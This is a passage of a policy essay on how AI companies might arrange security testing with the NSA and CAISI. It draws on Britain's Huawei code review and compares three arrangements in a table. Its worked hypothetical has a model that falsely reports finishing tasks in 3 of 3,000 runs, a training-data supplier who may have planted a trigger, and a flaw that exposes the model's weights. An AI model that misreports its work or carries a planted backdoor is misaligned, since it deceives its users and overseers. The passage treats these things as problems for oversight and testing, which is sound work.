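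Britain has tried publishing findings and using outside auditors in its dealings with Huawei. From 2010 the Chinese company paid for a center in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances examined the code in its telephone equipment. Later a board chaired by the head of the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw the center and published a report every year, and Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't controlling the work. In 2019 the board reported, without publishing Huawei's code, that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

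But the auditors were there to protect the government from Huawei. An AI company would also want auditors to check the agency, for instance by reading the logs of who opened its files. They would need clearances, and the company would have to trust them without seeing what they saw. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord won't do this, since their job is to check the companies. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Clayton's task force, has suggested that such auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify their work (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

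The simplest term to include in a partnership agreement is an end date, which forces both sides to decide whether to continue. The telegraph companies' arrangement under SHAMROCK had no end date, and the program ran for thirty years.

Any of these promises may be hard to enforce. A company would rarely find out that the NSA had broken one, and if it did, the evidence might be secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court granted neither side relief in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the builders of a stealth aircraft, because a trial would have exposed military secrets. Companies should therefore keep the agreement itself unclassified and rely more on a good auditor than on the right to sue.

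### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a company asks the government to test an unreleased model for vulnerability to theft and signs of deception. The testers find a previously unknown flaw in a free program that the company uses to run the model. An intruder could use the flaw to reach the weights, and Chinese developers use the same program. The testers also find that the model deceives its user in 3 of 3,000 runs by reporting that it finished a task when it hadn't. Meanwhile, the NSA has intercepted a message suggesting that a foreign intelligence service has bribed someone at a firm that supplies the company's training data.

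| | Defense office inside a spy agency | CAISI in front, NSA behind | NSA bound by a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flaw | The agency's spies may learn of it first and argue for keeping it | CAISI can tell the company at once, but the NSA may hear too | The company learns by the agreed date, and the spies only after the repair |
| The deception | The company learns. Other developers learn only if the agency publishes | The company and CAISI learn. Other developers learn only if the White House allows it | The company learns, and others after an agreed delay |
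| The bribed supplier | The defenders may know. The company gets a vague warning | CAISI's testers know only if they hold clearances | The NSA's testers may know. The company gets a vague warning |

Working through CAISI doesn't fully keep a flaw from the intelligence agencies, because the NSA is the secretariat for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government uses to decide whether to disclose flaws. Even when a flaw is found in open government research and doesn't need a review, the finder is supposed to notify the secretariat. The contract gives the company the strongest promise, but the company would depend on the NSA's hackers to keep it.

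The company can reduce what the NSA learns by giving it access to the network but not the model. The agency's testers could try to steal a dummy file of random numbers as large as the real weights. They would find the same security holes and learn nothing about the model. That wouldn't work for the hacking benchmark, which requires running the model.

The number of runs matters more for detecting the deception than who holds the file, and a team that ran the test only 300 times would probably have missed it. CAISI may not be able to afford thousands of long runs, and the NSA may not think to use its computers that way. A contract can set the number of runs in advance and require the agency to publish it with the result. But a contract can't give the NSA's testers experience in studying models, and CAISI's staff would probably do better on this task with the same computers.

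The bribed supplier is the hardest part for a civilian office. The model may be deceiving people because of an unintended effect of its training, or because the supplier planted a trigger in the data. The October guidance doesn't count the second case as a control incident, because an adversary caused the behaviour. CAISI's testers would have the transcripts and the NSA would have the intercept, and neither could tell the two cases apart alone. CAISI's agreements already provide for testing in classified settings, so a few of its testers with the right clearances could examine both the transcripts and the intercept. Someone at the NSA would still have to realise that a message about a data supplier was worth showing them.
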